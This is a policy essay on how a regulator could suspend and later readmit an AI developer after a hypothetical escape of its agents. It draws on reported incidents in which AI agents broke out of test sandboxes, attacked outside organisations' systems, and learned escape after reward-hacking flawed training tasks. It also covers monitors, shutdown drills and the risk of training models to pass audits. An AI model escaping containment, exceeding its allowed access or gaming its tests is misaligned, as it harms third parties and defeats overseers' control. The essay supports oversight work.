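Suppose a company sells a chatbot and an agent service, and runs a stronger, unreleased model in its own laboratory. An engineer warns managers about a gap in the network around the laboratory's agents, but they postpone the repair for two months to avoid delaying a product launch. During those months, several hundred agents working on a coding test escape. Without being told to, they break into the systems of 30 outside organisations and destroy records at a payments company. The victims lose $150 million. Suppose also that a regulator has clear legal power to restrict the company, which few regulators now have.

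The ignored warning and the scale of the damage are invented, but the rest resembles incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in tests that should have had no internet connection. In both cases the harm came from the developer's own testing, not from customers.

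A fine alone may not be enough, because it would leave the agents running. The managers also gained from the early launch while the company bore the risk, and Arlen and Kahan thought imposed duties were justified in such cases.

### What to restrict

The regulator could restrict public releases, internal use, large training runs or a single product line.

| Restriction | Would it have prevented the damage? | What else it would stop | Choice in this case |
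|---|---|---|---|
| All public releases | No, because the model was not on sale | The chatbot and every other product | No |
| Internal use of the model | Yes | Research that relies on the model | Yes, except in sealed environments |
| All large training runs | No | Future models, including safer ones | Hold in reserve |
| The agent service | No, but it may have the same faults | Customers' automated work | Yes, if it uses the same family of models |

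A ban on public releases would punish the company without stopping the dangerous activity, as the cap on Wells Fargo's size did. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release. So the order should cover the whole family of models involved, wherever the company runs them, and bar any agent built on that family from accessing outside systems.

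The chatbot could stay on sale, because how a company runs a model greatly affects the model's behaviour. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A regulator should have someone other than OpenAI repeat that measurement before relying on it.

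Training needs a narrower restriction. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while versions without that training misbehaved less. The company in the hypothetical case should therefore stop training the affected model family until a reviewer has checked the training tasks, but it could go on training other models. OpenAI voluntarily did roughly this when it stopped all training and use of its prototype and of models derived from it.

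The case for a narrow ban rests partly on the fall in patents at companies with corporate monitors, which is weak evidence. A better reason is that developers now use AI to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on a study of this at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explained most of the increase. If it explained all of it, a developer that couldn't use AI for research for three months would make only about as much progress as it now makes in six weeks. A ban on one model family would slow the developer less, because researchers could switch to other models.

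Inspectors would also find internal use harder to check than a product on sale. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the prototype's family by 23 July and locked away the models, but on 29 July it found and shut down a low-traffic version it had missed while trying to find every copy. The order should therefore require records from the company's computing suppliers as well as a sworn statement.

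### How long the ban should last

A year is a short time in banking. Wells Fargo's asset cap cost it about 5 per cent of growth in the first year. AI moves much faster, and the best-known measure of its speed comes from METR, which estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that implies growth by a factor of

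2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every 131 days, for models released since 2023. The table shows how much that length would increase for the leading models during a ban at each rate of growth.

| Length of ban | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
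| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 48 times |

The trend is a reasonably robust description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which METR's method leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If the November figure were off by 10 per cent, growth would still be between 8 and 13 times a year.

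METR's chart may be a poor guide to ordinary work, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from the chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. A regulator should therefore treat tenfold as an upper estimate of what a banned company's customers would miss. Even a twofold gap would make a year's ban far more costly than Wells Fargo's first year.

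The same speed makes safety tests go out of date. If the regulator designs a test for agents that can work alone for ten hours, then a year later, at METR's rate, the company would want to run agents that work for 100 hours. OpenAI found that longer work and harder tasks could make its agents more likely to join the attack. A test result should therefore expire after three months, or sooner if the company changes the model.

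A ban can also be too short for investigators to find out what went wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that they had no internet access. On 9 September, after a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said its earlier claims about what they believed had been too strong. A regulator writing conditions in July would have asked for better network checks and ignored the models' behaviour.

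A minimum ban of three months would fit the hypothetical case. It allows about eight weeks for an outside investigation, which was the length of METR's first agreement to study Anthropic's incidents, and a month for repairs and tests. A ban of that length would probably hurt the company but leave it able to compete. The choice of three months is a judgement, because no study has compared bans of different lengths on AI developers.

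The penalty for failing the review matters more than the minimum length of the ban. Suppose the agent service earns $100 million a month, a real safety programme costs $300 million and a sham one costs $50 million. If a company caught faking has to stay out for three more months and then build the real programme, reviewers must catch about 42 per cent of fakes to make reform cheaper. With a six-month extension, they need to catch only 28 per cent. The regulator should therefore add six months for deception but only one month for an honest shortfall, which would also give companies a reason to admit what does not work yet.

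The World Bank's list of banned companies includes some that have not applied for release in over a decade. A banned AI model that nobody is repairing could also be stolen. The regulator should therefore have to lift the ban within 12 months or persuade a court to extend it. A company that hasn't applied for release by then should lose the right to use the model family and hand any remaining copies to the regulator. If the regulator refuses release, the company should be able to have a judge review the technical grounds within 30 days. The World Bank hears only complaints that a refusal was arbitrary.

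### What the company has to prove

Tests before release are not yet good evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour as serious as its models showed in the incidents. It has since built tests that imitate the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Nobody knows what rate would be safe. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems.

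Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about "auditing" developers for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies report how their models behave on tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to pass. A company that had to pass a known test to end a ban would have a strong reason to train its models for that test.

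Testing ordinary runs would not solve this either, because the worst behaviour can be rare. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had broken into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such run, a reviewer would need about

3 × 23,500 ≈ 70,000

runs. Each of the runs that went wrong lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The rate would probably be higher among runs that had a way out, since most of the 141,006 may never have had one. Reviewers should therefore give the agents an apparent way out and see what they do.

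The company should mainly have to prove things that outsiders can measure. Reviewers and AI agents working for them would try to break out of the company's sealed environments, and the company would have to close every route they found. It would also have to show that it can stop all its agents quickly. Perez proposes a standing duty to be able to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. A regulator could test this with an unannounced drill. OpenAI took about three days after first suspecting its own agents to shut down the workloads it had identified, so one hour would be a demanding but reasonable limit.

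The regulator should also require monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and have reviewers test them on the actions the agents take, whatever reasons the agents give. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

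Anthropic has already used this kind of restart test on itself. In April it froze all changes to its main training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and restored each flawed task only after fixing it. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the automated warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use. An outside reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the warnings the company dismissed, as well as those it acted on.

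The company should then return in stages. OpenAI decided to restart its models one workload at a time, with limits on network access and on what each workload may do. The hypothetical company could start with agents that work only on its own code in a sealed environment, then let a few customers use the service, and then reopen it to everyone. At each stage, the official would get evidence that no test during the ban could supply.

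### Who decides, and who pays

A named official at the regulator should decide whether to lift the ban, using findings from outside reviewers, who should not simply adopt the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The order should therefore state any such thresholds before testing starts.

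The reviewers also need to see confidential evidence that the public cannot. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR kept the right to state that this had happened and to describe what was missing. The company has a fair reason to withhold such evidence from rivals, but not from the official who decides whether to lift a ban. That official should receive all the evidence and publish a version that describes what was left out.

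METR's access to Anthropic is unusually wide, but it depends on a voluntary agreement. Anthropic and METR must both consent to extend their agreement on the incidents, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Perez proposes that the law guarantee access for supervisors and independent evaluators. In September, Anthropic's Amodei had proposed putting evaluators inside the companies, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Those promises show that close access is workable, but a company under a ban should not be able to end it.

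Skilled reviewers are scarce. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), the outside study of how OpenAI's agents behaved, had three contributors, two from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety group. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and since October a METR team has been working inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. If a regulator banned two developers at once, it would need many of the same people to review both.

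Reviewers also bring security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and later probed its systems for internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Reviewers of unreleased models should therefore work on the company's own systems and take no copies away.

Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in a developer or depend on it. But the experiment on auditors in Gujarat suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays evaluators. The regulator should charge all large developers a fee, pool the money, and use it to pay reviewers whom the regulator assigns. A $10 million review would cost 0.1 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year.

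The researchers in Gujarat also had a second team repeat some of the measurements. That would be hard to copy where reviewers use judgement, but the regulator could plant a few faults in the company's test environment and count how many the reviewers find. The regulator would have to tell the company's security staff about the faults and remove them afterwards.

### After the company returns

The company should stay under supervision for at least two years after the ban ends, with unannounced inspections and a new review whenever it starts running a more capable model. The reasons are the relapses at nursing homes and police departments and the speed at which AI is improving. At METR's rate, the length of task that the company's agents can handle would double more than six times in two years, so its staff would be controlling systems quite different from those the reviewers approved.

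Anthropic's experience also suggests that inspectors should look beyond the original failure. Starting in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had done so by early summer. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the incidents it reported in July took place.

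The order should also set escalating penalties. A late report would bring a daily fine, and a failed drill would stop the affected workload. If agents got out again through negligence, or the company lied, the full ban would return at once and could then cover all large training runs. The chief executive and the head of safety should sign the yearly certificate, because managers in this case had put a launch ahead of a repair. If the company sold the model, the order would bind the buyer.

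These choices do not rest on equally good evidence.

| Choice | Finding behind it | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers paid from a common pool | The Gujarat experiment | Good evidence, but from factories |
| Supervision for two years after return | Relapse at nursing homes and police departments | Moderate; the two years are a judgement |
| Ban limited to one family of models | Fewer patents at monitored companies, and Wells Fargo's cap | Weak statistics, one case |
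| Deadline and appeal | Companies that never apply to the World Bank | Clear records of the problem, no test of the cure |
| Larger penalty for faking than for falling short | A simple model of costs | Logic, with invented numbers |
| Three-month minimum | The time Anthropic needed to revise its account | One case, mostly judgement |
| Test results expire after three months | METR's doubling time | Good for tests, disputed for ordinary work |

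### Copies and rivals

All of this assumes that the company still controls the model. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone could have copied them and run the model without permission. No order to the developer could retrieve those copies, and the regulator could only stop the company from publishing the next version. The order should therefore forbid the company to publish weights from the affected model family, even after the ban ends, until the official has decided separately whether to allow it. Publication could not be undone, whereas a mistaken return of the agent service could be corrected at the next inspection.

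A ban on one developer also leaves its rivals free to continue, and they may have the same weakness. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one. It began on 23 July and had found three by the next day, but it missed a fourth until August. When a regulator bans one developer, it should therefore tell the others what it learned about the cause and ask them to search their own records within a week or two. Otherwise customers will move to an unmonitored company that may be just as careless.

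Rivals would also gain ground during a ban, and that could tempt all of them to move faster. In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to pace AI development deliberately. Amodei's September proposal included coordinated checkpoints for capabilities. An agreement of that kind would make a ban on one company less damaging to it and less useful to its competitors, but as Perez points out, proposals about pace do not establish who can stop a system that is already running.

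### National security and moving abroad

Governments may need the banned model, for example if the agent service helps defend power companies against hackers. A ban that cuts off those customers could cause more harm than it prevents, and if it covered enough of the economy, a president would probably reverse it, as happened with ZTE. The ban should therefore let named users keep using the model in sealed environments with an inspector present, on the condition that the company gives up the profit. The early return of Mythos 5 and Wells Fargo's emergency loans are precedents. The exception works only if officials keep the list of users short. If they cannot, the ban is too broad and they should narrow it openly.

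The objection about national competition is harder to answer, since a country that stops its best developer may fall behind one that does not. A three-month ban on one model family would set the country back much less than a general halt, because the developer's other models and all its domestic rivals could keep operating. But unlike a general halt, it would do little about risks that every developer shares.

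The company might also move abroad and run the same agents in a foreign data centre, where the regulator has no inspectors. Moving would not help it escape a ban on sales, because its customers would stay where they are. The order should bind the parent company and its managers wherever the agents run, and could bind the suppliers of computing power, as Perez suggests for emergency orders. A short ban helps because moving a laboratory would probably take longer than three months. A company can move its legal base more easily, as Italy's regulator found with OpenAI. Two or three governments would need to agree to enforce each other's bans, as the development banks do.

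### Safety research and hidden incidents

A ban on internal use could stop safety research. Anthropic worked out how its models had behaved by rerunning them from different points in the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. It could not have done this if a regulator had ordered it to delete the models or stop all use. The order should let researchers study the model in a sealed environment once a reviewer has approved the work. Companies would be tempted to call ordinary product work safety research, so the reviewer should approve each project rather than a general category.

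A slowdown does not have to take staff away from safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents. OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic's transfer of engineers shows that pausing product work can free people for repairs. But both companies chose when to slow down. Under an order, a company might assign its best people to passing the review and neglect problems the review did not cover, as one Wells Fargo executive thought the bank was doing.

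The most serious objection is that companies might hide incidents, because regulators depend on what companies tell them. Of the three organisations that Claude models had broken into, two had not noticed when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. If disclosure had meant an automatic ban, OpenAI might never have made the disclosure that led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to look.

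A regulator can reduce this danger by banning only negligent companies that cause serious harm, and by treating companies that report promptly more gently than those that hide. Suppose a company that reports its own incident faces a three-month ban, and outsiders discover one hidden incident in three. Reporting costs less only if the ban for a hidden incident lasts more than

3 ÷ (1/3) = 9 months

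so the ban for concealment should last at least a year. If outsiders discover only one in ten, it would have to exceed 30 months, which is close to a permanent exclusion in a market that moves this fast. The regulator therefore also has to raise the chance of discovery, by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do, protecting and rewarding employees who report, and making the managers who conceal an incident personally liable. Companies that have incidents without negligence should face no ban at all, only a duty to report and repair.

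Nobody has tested whether this would preserve the openness that developers showed in 2026. Prosecutors already offer lighter terms to companies that report their own misconduct, but most experience with this comes from bribery and fraud cases, where a company can often confirm what happened by searching its accounts and emails. To find the break-ins by its own models, Anthropic had to search first 141,006 and then about 481 million records. A company that wanted to avoid a ban could decide not to run such a search, and would not have to destroy any evidence.
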